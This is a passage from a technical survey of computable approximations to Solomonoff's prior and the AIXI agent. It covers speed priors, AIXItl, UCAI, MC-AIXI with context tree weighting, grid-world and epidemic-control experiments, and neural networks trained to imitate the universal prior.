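The limit computable oracle has no useful bound on how long its answers take to settle. At stage 10 there are 1,025^10, or about 10^30, possible tables of answers to ten questions. Two players who stop the search at different stages may use different tables and so no longer share an oracle.

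As with a single agent, a computable rule for stopping the search makes a player's policy computable. In matching pennies, some computable opponent then limits player 1 to winning about half the rounds, although a player who could predict this opponent would win every round.

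## Priors and agents with bounded computation time

The error in an approximation of Solomonoff's prior M is unknown because a short program may run for any length of time before printing its next symbol and still add its full weight. We can bound the error if we divide each program's weight by the number of steps it needs to print the string. A two-bit program that takes a billion steps then adds only 0.25 divided by a billion. The original weights sum to at most one, so all the programs that need more than T steps add at most 1/T between them. An algorithm can therefore stop every program after T steps with an error of at most 1/T. The resulting prior is computable, but it favours data that are quick to generate.

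### The speed prior and a variant

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He argued that whatever computes our universe probably has limited resources, so the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, starting from the beginning each time. In phase 3, for example, the two one-bit programs get four steps each, the four two-bit programs get two, and the eight three-bit programs get one, which makes 24 steps in total. The speed prior is

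$$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x\ \text{in phase}\ i}2^{-|p|}$$

Schmidhuber also describes the speed prior as a random experiment. We toss a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, we allow the computation 2^i steps. We then run a universal machine, tossing the coin for each program bit it reads and halving the allowance each time. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x.

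Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that divides by the running time directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps p needs to print x. In FAST, p first prints x in phase |p| + log₂ t(p,x), rounded up, and again in every later phase. Its contributions to Schmidhuber's prior add up to about 2^(−2|p|)/t(p,x), which means this prior penalizes length twice. For example, a 10-bit program that prints x in 1,024 steps adds 2^−10 to M, 2^−20 to the variant and 2^−29 to Schmidhuber's prior.

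Under both priors, slow programs for a sequence eventually have negligible weight compared with fast ones as the sequence grows. For example, suppose a 20-bit program prints the sequence at one symbol per step. Under the variant, the programs that need at least n² steps to print the first n symbols have a combined weight of at most 2^20/n times that of the 20-bit program. After a billion symbols, this bound is about 0.1 percent.

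The following table gives the main results that Filan and colleagues prove.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute it for any string of n symbols | exponential, not polynomial | doubly exponential, not polynomial |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Errors on such a sequence | at most of order log n | at most of order log n |
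| Random data from a measure computable in polynomial time | no useful bound known | few extra errors |

### What the two priors learn

Suppose a measure μ generates the data, and a program can calculate μ(x) up to a constant factor in time polynomial in the length of x. Let L_μ be the expected number of errors that a predictor with knowledge of μ makes in n steps, and L_S the number for a predictor based on the variant. Filan and colleagues prove that

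$$L_S-L_\mu\ \le\ 2D_n+2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

D_n is the expected logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability for the data to the variant's. If D_n is 70 after a million steps and the informed predictor has made 100,000 errors, the variant's predictor makes at most about 5,400 more. When M replaces the variant, D_n stays below a constant, so making the predictor computable adds a term that grows with log n.

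The proof uses a machine that turns coin flips into data distributed according to μ. The shortest input that makes it print x has about −log₂ μ(x) bits, and decoding this input takes polynomial time. The variant therefore gives x at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, a loss of order log n bits. Schmidhuber's prior penalizes length twice, so the same argument yields only μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For a million fair coin flips, squaring μ(x) weakens the bound by another million bits, which makes it useless. For a deterministic sequence, μ(x) is 1, so squaring it does not weaken the bound.

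Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no comparable guarantee for random data, but they leave the question open. Schmidhuber assumes that the data are not random. In *The New AI*, he predicts that a fast pseudorandom generator produces apparently random events such as beta decay, and that large-scale quantum computation will not work well.

### Running times

After k phases of FAST, the later phases can together add at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's prior. The corresponding bound for the variant is weaker, at 2/(k+1). There are 2^(k+1) programs with k + 1 bits, and if each printed x in k + 1 steps, they would together add 1/(k+1). To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, FAST needs 7 phases, or 1,538 steps, for Schmidhuber's prior and 199 phases, or about 3 × 10^62 steps, for the variant.

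Prediction requires a small relative error, because the probability of a long string is tiny. Schmidhuber's prior gives every string of n symbols at least 2^(−2n), up to a polynomial factor, so about 2n phases are enough and the running time is exponential. The variant gives each string at least about 2^−n, but its error bound falls so slowly that the algorithm needs about 2^n phases. Since each phase takes at least twice as long as the one before, the running time is doubly exponential.

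Much less computation is needed if a program p prints the sequence in polynomial time f(n). Schmidhuber's prior then gives the first n symbols a probability of at least 2^(−2|p|)/f(n), so the number of phases grows only with log f(n). The total number of steps is polynomial, although the constant factor can be large. For a 20-bit program, 2^(2|p|) is about a trillion. The algorithm doesn't need p or f as input, because it can stop once the total probability it has found for x is much larger than 2^−k. Prediction also requires the probability of the wrong next symbol, which isn't too small either, because a slightly longer program can run p for n symbols and then print the wrong one. For the variant, the number of phases grows with f(n) itself, so the running time is exponential even on these sequences.

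The diagonal argument that showed M is incomputable also shows that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program could approximate one of them to within a small percentage, then a sequence constructed to make the approximation's predictions wrong at every step would also be computable in polynomial time. This is a contradiction, because the predictions should make only about log n errors on such a sequence. Filan and colleagues remark that M and both speed priors each predict a certain class of sequences well, but none of them belongs to the class it predicts well.

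Fixing the polynomial in advance avoids this result. Filan and colleagues describe a predictor by Vladimir Vovk (1989) that runs in polynomial time and learns all measures within a chosen polynomial time bound, provided that a program of only about log n bits can calculate the probability of n symbols. It may fail on measures that need a higher polynomial. The variant has no such limit, but it takes longer to run. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a speed prior with a fixed program length and a polynomial time limit, which is not guaranteed to approach the full prior.

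### Fast data that are hard to predict

Filan and colleagues also left open whether their error bounds can be improved and how to narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds on running time. Later work has focused on the related question of whether any efficient method can predict all data that an efficient program generates.

Most cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) reports a 1990 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly if one-way functions exist. Universal extrapolation is the task of sampling continuations of the output of any polynomial-time randomized program with the right probabilities. For example, a program might choose a random 256-bit key and use it to generate a stream of pseudorandom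 bits. After several hundred bits, the data usually determine the key, so a predictor with unlimited time could continue the stream. An efficient predictor would have to find the key without trying anywhere near 2^256 possibilities.

*Learning with Simulators* (2026) states a similar result for universal distributions with a time bound: roughly, an efficient program can calculate their probabilities only if one-way functions don't exist. Its learning method needs only approximate samples, which are easier to get because one can run a randomly chosen program within the time bound. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys ways to turn estimates of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit) into efficient predictors. It notes that the most general learning problems are intractable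 if cryptographic conjectures hold, while more restricted ones are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

### An agent with a computable prior

A prior ρ has a computable ε-optimal policy if the discount is computable and ρ is a computable mixture of environments that gives every finite history positive probability. A program can then calculate ρ's conditional probabilities up to the effective horizon and plan with the same expectimax search as in a known environment. This result is the lowest case of Leike and Hutter's theorem that some ε-optimal policy is no higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than the value function. An exactly optimal policy may still be incomputable because of ties between actions.

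Schmidhuber's *The New AI* proposes an agent of this kind, called AIS, which uses the speed prior in place of M. For such an agent, the choice between the recursive value V and the iterative value W matters a great deal. A program needs at least n steps to print n symbols, so the speed priors give all strings of length n a total probability of at most about 1/n. An interaction that continues forever therefore has probability zero, and W is 0 for every policy. V remains useful, but it treats the missing probability as a risk that the interaction ends. If nearly all the weight belongs to a program that prints one symbol per step, that weight falls to 1,000/1,100 of its earlier value between steps 1,000 and 1,100, and the agent plans as if the interaction had a 9 percent chance of ending in that time. Normalizing the prior at each step removes this effect and keeps the prior computable.

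The same shrinkage limits Schmidhuber's guarantee for AIS. He states that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior dominates the true environment. This condition excludes every environment that never ends, because the probabilities of such an environment sum to one at every length n, and a prior whose total falls like 1/n cannot dominate it. Filan and colleagues' bound for the variant covers never-ending data because it allows the prior to be smaller than the true probabilities by a polynomial factor.

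A speed prior's loss in a slow environment depends on how slow the environment is. Suppose a program p generates a fixed sequence of percepts and needs t(n) steps for the first n. The variant's total prediction loss is at most |p| + log₂ t(n) bits. For a million binary percepts, the second term is 60 bits if t(n) = n³ and 1,000 bits if t(n) = 2^√n. If t(n) = 2^n, it is a million bits, which is what a predictor loses by treating every percept as a fair coin flip. The variant can therefore learn environments that take somewhat longer than polynomial time, but the guarantee becomes worthless at exponential time. A prior with a strict time limit may give a slower environment no weight at all, and no amount of data can correct this.

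The agent's policy is computable, so the agent also receives no reward in the environment that Lattimore and Hutter use against computable policies, which rewards only departures from the policy. This environment must compute the agent's choices to produce percepts, so it needs about as much computing time as the agent.

### Models that always finish

Hutter considered a mixture of environments that each have a description of at most l bits and take at most t steps to compute. With A actions, E percepts and a horizon of h steps, the agent needs time of order (AE)^h · 2^l · t to choose an action. For two actions, two percepts, h = 10, l = 20 and t = 1,000, this is about 10^15 steps. An agent that knew the environment and searched the same tree would need about 10^9. Hutter found this comparison uninteresting in practice because beating a brute-force search is not much of an achievement. In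 chess, for example, a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) removes both limits. Katayama writes the environment models in a language whose programs always finish, such as a typed lambda calculus, and gives longer programs less weight without excluding any. Every program an algorithm runs will then produce an answer, and running enough programs makes the total weight of the rest as small as required, so the algorithm can bound its error. Katayama proves that for a finite horizon the value of each action is computable to any precision.

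Exact ties remain a problem, so Katayama subtracts a small random amount from each program's weight, such as a fraction of up to 2^−64. Two actions then have equal values with probability zero, except when the algorithm knows the values are identical and can skip the comparison. He calls this agent UCAI and proves that it can compute the best action with probability one. If two values were tied before the change, however, they may differ only after about 64 binary digits. Calculating that many digits may require running all programs of up to about 64 bits, of which there are more than 10^19. Under a deadline, the agent can choose at random among the actions that look best in the digits calculated so far.

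No language whose programs all finish can express every computable environment, by the same diagonal argument that showed that M must include silent programs. Katayama replies that a realistic environment doesn't complete an arbitrarily long computation between two percepts. It can still contain a computer that runs forever, because the model can simulate a few steps of that computer at a time. The reply is reasonable for physical environments, but it means UCAI lacks AIXI's full generality. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that UCAI's computing time is a further obstacle.

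### AIXItl

Hutter's best-known computable agent, AIXItl, limits the policies it considers but not the environments. His first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), already contains the idea of running all policies up to a certain size and following the best. Deciding which is best is difficult because a policy's expected reward under the universal mixture ξ is incomputable.

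Hutter therefore considers programs that output two things in each cycle, an action and a number, which he calls the claimed reward. A program is valid if this number never exceeds the reward that ξ predicts for following the program from then on. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Generate every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is valid. Keep the programs for which a proof exists.
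2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps on the history so far. If a program doesn't finish, replace its claim with 0.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Suppose three programs remain. In the first cycle, program A outputs action α with a claimed value of 0.4, program B outputs action β with a claimed value of 0.6, and program C doesn't finish in time. AIXItl takes β. If C finishes in the next cycle and has the highest claimed value, AIXItl takes C's action. A program that always claimed the maximum value would already have been excluded, because no proof of its validity exists.

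AIXItl's computation time per cycle is of order t · 2^l. For l = 20 and t = 1,000, it may have to run about a million programs for 1,000 steps each, a billion steps in all. With l = 100, the total is about 10^33 steps. The initial search for proofs takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. Checking all candidate proofs of 1,000 bits would take around 10^307 steps.

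Hutter proves that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits l and t and has a validity proof of length at most l_P. He also expects AIXItl to converge to AIXI in some sense as all three limits grow, because the best value is lower semicomputable if it is not divided by the probability of the history. A program can compute lower bounds on this value for a fixed time and use the highest one as its claim. According to Hutter, such programs are provably valid, and their claims approach the best possible value as they are given more time.

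However, the theorem compares the agents' claims, not the rewards they receive. A valid claim is a guarantee only if the agent keeps following the same program. For example, program A might claim 0.8 in one cycle and only 0.5 in the next, although following it would still bring 0.8. If program B then claims 0.6 and would bring exactly that, AIXItl switches to B and ends up with 0.6 instead of the 0.8 it first claimed.

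Hutter lists further limitations. A program may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high claim, or it may be valid without having a short enough proof. Programs must also continue plans that other programs started, which can be as difficult as taking over another player's game of chess. In Hutter's example of encrypted messages, AIXI needs little data to learn to decrypt a message with a public key, because "find the prime factors of the key, then decrypt" has a short description. AIXItl would have to carry out the factorization, and no practical amount of computing time is enough for that.

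*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* objects that a computing time of t · 2^l is infeasible and grows without limit as AIXItl approaches AIXI. This is correct, but the paper and Katayama both describe AIXItl as an agent that limits its models of the environment, which fits Hutter's time-limited mixture. Katayama argues that UCAI is more powerful because it allows longer environment models. Given that description, the argument doesn't settle how UCAI compares with the proof-based AIXItl.

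Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that removes the factor 2^l. Given a slow program, it searches for proofs that some other program always gives the same output within a certain time. It then runs the program with the lowest proven time bound. *The New AI* reports that this reduces the multiplicative slowdown to a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε > 0. But the proof search adds a constant to the running time, and Hutter describes this constant as even larger than the factor it replaces.

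## Planning with a restricted class of models

AIXItl and Hutter's proof-searching algorithm are far too slow to run because they consider a huge range of programs. One way to get a working agent is to exclude most programs from the start. If the remaining models are simple enough, an algorithm can calculate the whole mixture exactly, and only planning needs an approximation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) takes this approach and describes the result as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The results below are from the journal version, published in 2011.

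### Prediction suffix trees

The agent encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits and predicts the bits of each percept one at a time. Its models are prediction suffix trees. The agent reads the history backwards from the latest bit, taking one branch of the tree for a 0 and the other for a 1, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. For example, a tree may have one leaf for histories that end in 1, one for those that end in 10 and one for those that end in 00. If the leaf for 10 has probability 0.3, the tree assigns probability 0.3 to a 1 after the history 1110.

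The agent has to learn these probabilities. Each leaf counts the bits that have followed its context so far and applies the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. After a zeros and b ones, the estimate is

$$P(\text{next bit is }1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

Without any data, the estimate is 1/2. After two zeros and a one, it is 1.5/4 = 0.375. If the next bit is a one, the estimate rises to 2.5/5 = 0.5, and if it is a zero, it falls to 1.5/5 = 0.3.

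The agent also has to learn which tree to use, so it mixes all trees up to a maximum depth D. The prior comes from a code for the shape of a tree. Starting from the root, we write a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf above depth D. Leaves at depth D need no symbol because the tree can't branch there. A tree whose code has Γ bits gets weight 2^−Γ, and these weights sum to exactly one. With D = 3, the tree with three leaves has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. Γ replaces the complexity K in AIXI's prior and, unlike K, can be computed.

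### Context tree weighting

There are 5 trees of depth at most 2 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Each further level roughly squares the number. Veness and colleagues could use depths between 32 and 96 because context tree weighting, an algorithm that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, calculates the sum over all the trees without listing them.

The algorithm stores a single large tree in which every node, not just every leaf, counts the bits that have followed its context. Let KT_n be the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits counted at node n, and let n0 and n1 be the two nodes below n. The weighted probability of node n is

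$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

At depth D, the weighted probability at node n is just KT_n. At shallower nodes, the first term of the formula covers the trees that have a leaf at n, and the second covers those that branch there. Expanding the formula at the root produces one term for every tree, with weight 2^−Γ. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to depth D, so each update takes time proportional to D.

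With D = 1 there are only two trees, each with weight 1/2. One has a single leaf for all histories, and the other has separate leaves for histories that end in 0 and in 1. Suppose the history begins with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues with 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. In the second tree, the same bit occurs twice at each leaf, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the four bits have probability 9/64. This is six times the probability under the first tree, so the second tree's weight rises to 6/7. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/2 under the first tree and 5/6 under the second, which gives 11/14, or about 0.79, under the mixture.

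Two changes adapt the algorithm for use in an agent. Actions enter the history as context, but the algorithm doesn't predict them. Each bit of the percept also gets its own context tree, so the statistics for a reward bit, for example, stay separate from those for an observation bit.

Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions converge if the next percept always depends in the same way on a fixed number of recent steps, and D is large enough to cover those steps. Consider a single binary sequence produced by a tree with L leaves. Over n bits, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the tree and its probabilities by at most

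$$\Gamma+L\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{L}+1\right)\ \text{bits}$$

once n is at least L. For the tree with three leaves and a million bits, this is about 36 bits. Solomonoff's prior has a constant bound for any computable measure, whereas this one grows with log n because the estimator has to learn each leaf's probability ever more precisely.

### Sampling the search tree

The mixture's probabilities are fractions and the rewards in these experiments are whole numbers, so a program could calculate the exact value of every action over a horizon of m steps and detect ties. Restricting the class makes these values computable, but the full expectimax search is still far too large. In the largest test below, each step takes 26 bits to encode, so there are up to about 2 × 10^31 sequences over four steps.

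The planner, called ρUCT, samples possible futures from the mixture and spends most of its samples on promising actions. It is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had proved successful in computer Go. Starting with a tree that contains only the current history, it repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Move down the tree from the current history. At each history, choose an action by the rule given below, then draw the next percept from the mixture.
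2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. From there, choose actions at random and keep drawing percepts until the path is m steps long.
4. Add up the rewards along the path and update the average at every history it passed through.

The agent then compares the average rewards of the actions available now and takes the best. In step 1, the planner tries every action once and afterwards chooses the one with the highest value of

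$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where V̂(ha) is the average reward found so far after taking action a at history h, T counts visits, and C is a constant. Suppose C = 1 and the planner has visited a history 100 times. It tried one action 90 times, with a scaled average of 0.6, and the other 10 times, with 0.5. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so it tries the second action again. The second term shrinks as an action gets more visits, so a bad action soon gets few further trials, but never none.

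As the number of samples grows, the sampled tree approaches the full expectimax tree. For every ε > 0, the probability that the estimated value is within ε of the true m-step value goes to one, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero. This follows from an earlier theorem for finite-horizon MDPs if one treats every history as a state. The result doesn't bound the error after a given number of samples, such as 500.

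The planner also updates the context trees on the imagined percepts during each sample, then reverses these updates afterwards. Like AIXI, it can therefore favor an action for the information it gives, provided the information leads to more reward within m steps.

### The results of 2011

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn while it took random actions at a declining rate. They then turned off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table below shows the scores and the resources needed for near-optimal results. The last column is for a simpler planner that builds no tree and averages random continuations after each possible first action.

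| Test | Steps of experience | Samples per action | Seconds per action | Reward per step | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
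| tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. Every choice has an expected reward of 0 in a random round, so the agent can play scissors without lowering its expected reward. It loses to rock a third of the time, and the opponent then repeats rock, so the agent wins the next round with paper. These guaranteed wins make up a quarter of all rounds, which gives an average reward of 0.25, and the agent reached this average. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, no player can average more than 1/18, or about 0.056, against the opponent used.

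The tree search matters most in the extended tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting, but has to stand up to open a door. The simpler planner lost reward on average because its random continuations rarely complete a plan of listening, standing up and then opening the right door. In most of the other tests, it did about as well as the tree search, which suggests that those tests mainly require a good model.

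The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every test where a comparison was possible. But Veness and colleagues chose the tree depth, planning horizon and exploration schedule separately for each test, so the results don't show that one fixed program can do well on all eight tests.

They also tried a version of the video game Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and what is in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. Each step took 26 bits, so its context of D = 96 bits covered less than four steps, and it planned only four steps ahead.

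### What each replacement gives up

The next table compares the parts of exact AIXI, with the recursive value, with what the agent uses in their place.

| Part of AIXI | Level | Replacement | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| predictions of the universal mixture | limit computable | mixture of suffix trees, calculated exactly | learning of every computable environment |
| weight 2^−K | lower semicomputable | weight 2^−Γ, calculated exactly | high weight for every environment with a short program |
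| optimal value | limit computable | value over m steps, estimated by sampling | rewards after m steps, and accuracy within them |
| optimal action | Δ3 | action with the highest estimate, with some random actions | optimality under the agent's own mixture |

The loss in the first row is the most serious. For any class of models, the sum of the expected squared prediction errors is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\ \bigl(-\ln w_\rho+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\bigr)$$

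where w_ρ is the prior weight of model ρ and D_n measures how much worse ρ predicts n steps than the true environment μ. If the class contains μ, the bound is a constant. If every model in the class loses a fixed amount per step, the bound grows in proportion to n and guarantees nothing.

For example, suppose an observation bit is 1 at every thousandth step and 0 otherwise, while the agent keeps repeating the same action. A short program can count to a thousand, so the universal mixture soon predicts the 1s. A suffix tree with a context of 96 bits makes the same prediction after step 500 as after step 999, because the context is the same at both. However much data the agent collects, it gives each 1 a probability of about 1/1000, and its log loss is about 11 bits per thousand steps.

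A tree may also be deep enough but too large. Suppose each bit is the parity of the previous 20, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. A short program can compute this, but the tree needs all 2^20 leaves. With D = 20, the tree's code has more than a million bits, and the agent has to learn the probability at each leaf separately.

Two agents with different depths may never agree. Suppose a 1 follows every eleventh 0. A context of 16 bits is enough to predict this sequence, but a context of 8 bits is not, because the history 00000000 occurs at four places in each cycle and only one of them precedes a 1. After that history, the shallower agent keeps predicting a 1 with probability 1/4, while the deeper one becomes nearly certain of the next bit. Neth warned that computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior can disagree permanently in this way.

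Even for environments inside the class, the theorems don't fully cover the agent that Veness and colleagues tested. They show that for a countable class of environments in which mistakes are never permanent, the average reward approaches the optimum if the agent plans to the end of its life. They acknowledge that their argument for applying this to suffix trees isn't completely rigorous, because the estimators make the class uncountable. The agent they tested planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead. Information that would increase reward only after that has no value to the planner, so they added random exploration. Another theorem shows that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows over a bounded horizon, but this result doesn't cover the value of actions it never tries.

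### Universal agents on grid worlds

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the same planner to compare several universal agents, most of which had been studied only in theory. The agents move through a maze, usually of 10 × 10 tiles. Each move gives a reward of −1, and hitting a wall gives −10. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so it can't tell the dispenser from an empty tile until it receives the reward of 100. The best policy is to find the dispenser and stay there.

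Listing every possible maze is infeasible, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two types of tile allows about 7 × 10^10 mazes. Aslanides and colleagues therefore used two smaller classes. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which leaves 100 models. In the second, the agent has a separate belief about each tile, so it can also learn the layout and the reward probabilities. Updating the beliefs in this second class takes the same time for a grid of any size.

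The planner looked 6 steps ahead and drew 600 samples per action, and the results are averages over 50 runs. With a discount of γ = 0.99, the effective horizon at a precision of 1 percent is 459 steps. The first 6 steps account for only about 6 percent of the total discount.

The Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI's counterpart for a restricted class, earned more with the second class than with the first. Aslanides and colleagues explain that a less informed agent has more to learn, so it is less likely to get stuck. With either class, the Bayes-optimal agent still largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20 × 20 maze it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, a failure that the theory of exploration predicts.

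Among the knowledge-seeking agents, the information-seeking one explored the most, especially with the second model class. In one run, it discovered more than 90 percent of the maze by step 440. The entropy-seeking agents explored less because the dispenser's random rewards attracted them. With the first class, they stayed at the dispenser once they found it.

Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, despite its asymptotic optimality. It goes to one possible location for the dispenser and waits there for a whole planning period, so it searches slowly. As in Cohen and colleagues' grid-worlds, it had trouble with locations beyond its planning horizon. But Thompson sampling plans with one model instead of a hundred, so it needs less computation. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10 steps.

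Another agent always acts on the simplest model that its observations have not yet refuted. In mazes where the dispenser always gives a reward, it clearly beat the Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior. This doesn't show a general advantage of simplicity, because all the models in the first class have equally long programs. Aslanides and colleagues instead ranked them by their position in a list, which happened to begin with dispenser locations near the agent's starting point.

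The Bayes-optimal agent also did worse when the dispenser always gave reward than when it did so at random. In the first case, a single visit to a tile ruled out one location completely, and soon all the remaining locations were farther away than the six steps the planner looked ahead. More certain knowledge led to less reward, which can't happen to an agent that plans exactly. These experiments therefore tested the planner as much as the agents' theoretical differences. They provide little evidence about a class that excludes the true environment, because with the first class the true maze was always one of the models.

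### Larger classes through logical features

A suffix tree branches on the most recent bits, but context tree weighting works equally well with trees that branch on other yes-or-no questions about the history. Veness and colleagues suggested this extension, and *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) implements it. Its agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, uses predicates written in higher-order logic, such as "the number of steps so far is a multiple of 7" or "the suspect appeared in at least 30 percent of the last 20 steps". With a suitable predicate, the tree needs only one branching point to predict a bit that is 1 at every thousandth step.

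The answers to all the predicates form an abstract state, and the agent models how these states and the rewards follow one another. Since too many predicates would make the trees unmanageable, a selection step first removes those that don't help to predict rewards. It works in three stages:

1. For each possible reward, estimate in which combinations of predicate values and actions that reward is unusually likely.
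2. Repeat this for many small random subsets of predicates, and in each one remove every predicate whose value makes no difference to the answer.
3. Keep the predicates that survive in a large enough share of the subsets that included them.

The agent matched or outperformed two methods based on decision trees in four small tests. One was the same rock-paper-scissors game, and another was a betting game in which the agent should bet only at multiples of certain numbers. In three of the tests it had 1,000 predicates to choose from, including deliberately useless ones.

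The main experiment was controlling an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and the agent sees only test results, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong. At each step it can do nothing, vaccinate one of five groups, or quarantine a share of the best-connected people. The agent loses 1 unit of reward for each person quarantined and 0.5 for each person vaccinated. It also loses reward for positive tests, and gains 2 per person for ending the epidemic.

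The selection kept between 23 and 34 of the 1,489 predicates. In the two experiments with a penalty of 10 for each positive test, the agent learned to end the epidemic early. It quarantined people almost all the time when the vaccine was weak and mostly vaccinated them when it was strong. The decision-tree methods didn't improve with experience. The agent also failed to improve when a random forest, a standard method, chose its predicates, so the original selection step was essential.

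Yang-Zhao and colleagues say that the agent's behaviour was probably not optimal, except perhaps with the weak vaccine. With the strong vaccine, it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice has no further effect, because its predicates lacked the necessary information. Much of the agent's success came from knowledge the designers supplied, such as which people are most central in the network and how to estimate the infection rate, so the evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents is not as strong as they claim.

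Their convergence theorem assumes that the given predicates can model the true environment, and it covers only reward prediction. The selection step restricts the class further, because the mixture gives no weight to models that use a removed predicate, whatever the agent later observes. The agent also keeps taking random actions 3 percent of the time instead of planning its exploration.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) presents DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent whose model class can grow while it runs. An outside source, such as a human expert, supplies new knowledge, which the agent turns into additional candidate models. In tests that again included epidemics on large networks, the agent adapted quickly to new knowledge and performed better with it. This addresses the problem of a class that excludes the true environment, but only if someone notices what is missing and can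 provide it.

AIQI, the agent from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts the reward that will follow each action instead of modelling the environment, so it does not need to search through possible futures. A restricted version would still need a good predictor in its class. The reward that follows an action also depends on the agent's later choices, so a class that is adequate for one policy may not be adequate for another.

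## Training neural networks to imitate the universal prior

Context tree weighting can compute an exact sum over all its models because they are so simple. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for programs in general, but we can easily draw random examples by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording what it prints. These outputs follow Solomonoff's prior M by definition. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generate many such outputs and train a neural network to predict them. The trained network then predicts the next symbol without running any programs.

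### From random programs to predictions

Some programs run forever, so the sampling needs limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues allow programs of at most L bits, stop each one after s steps, and cut the output off at n symbols. This gives a computable version of the prior,

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{\substack{|p|\le L,\ p\ \text{prints}\ x\\ \text{within}\ s\ \text{steps}}}2^{-|p|}$$

for strings x of up to n symbols. Raising the limits only adds programs to the sum, so M_{s,L,n}(x) rises towards M(x).

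With enough samples, one could predict by counting. Suppose 1,000 outputs begin with 01, and 200 of them end there. If 600 of the other 800 continue with a 1, the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.75. As the number of samples grows, this fraction converges to the prediction of the normalized prior, because it excludes the outputs that end after 01. But almost all strings of 100 symbols are missing from the sample, so a network has to generalize from similar strings.

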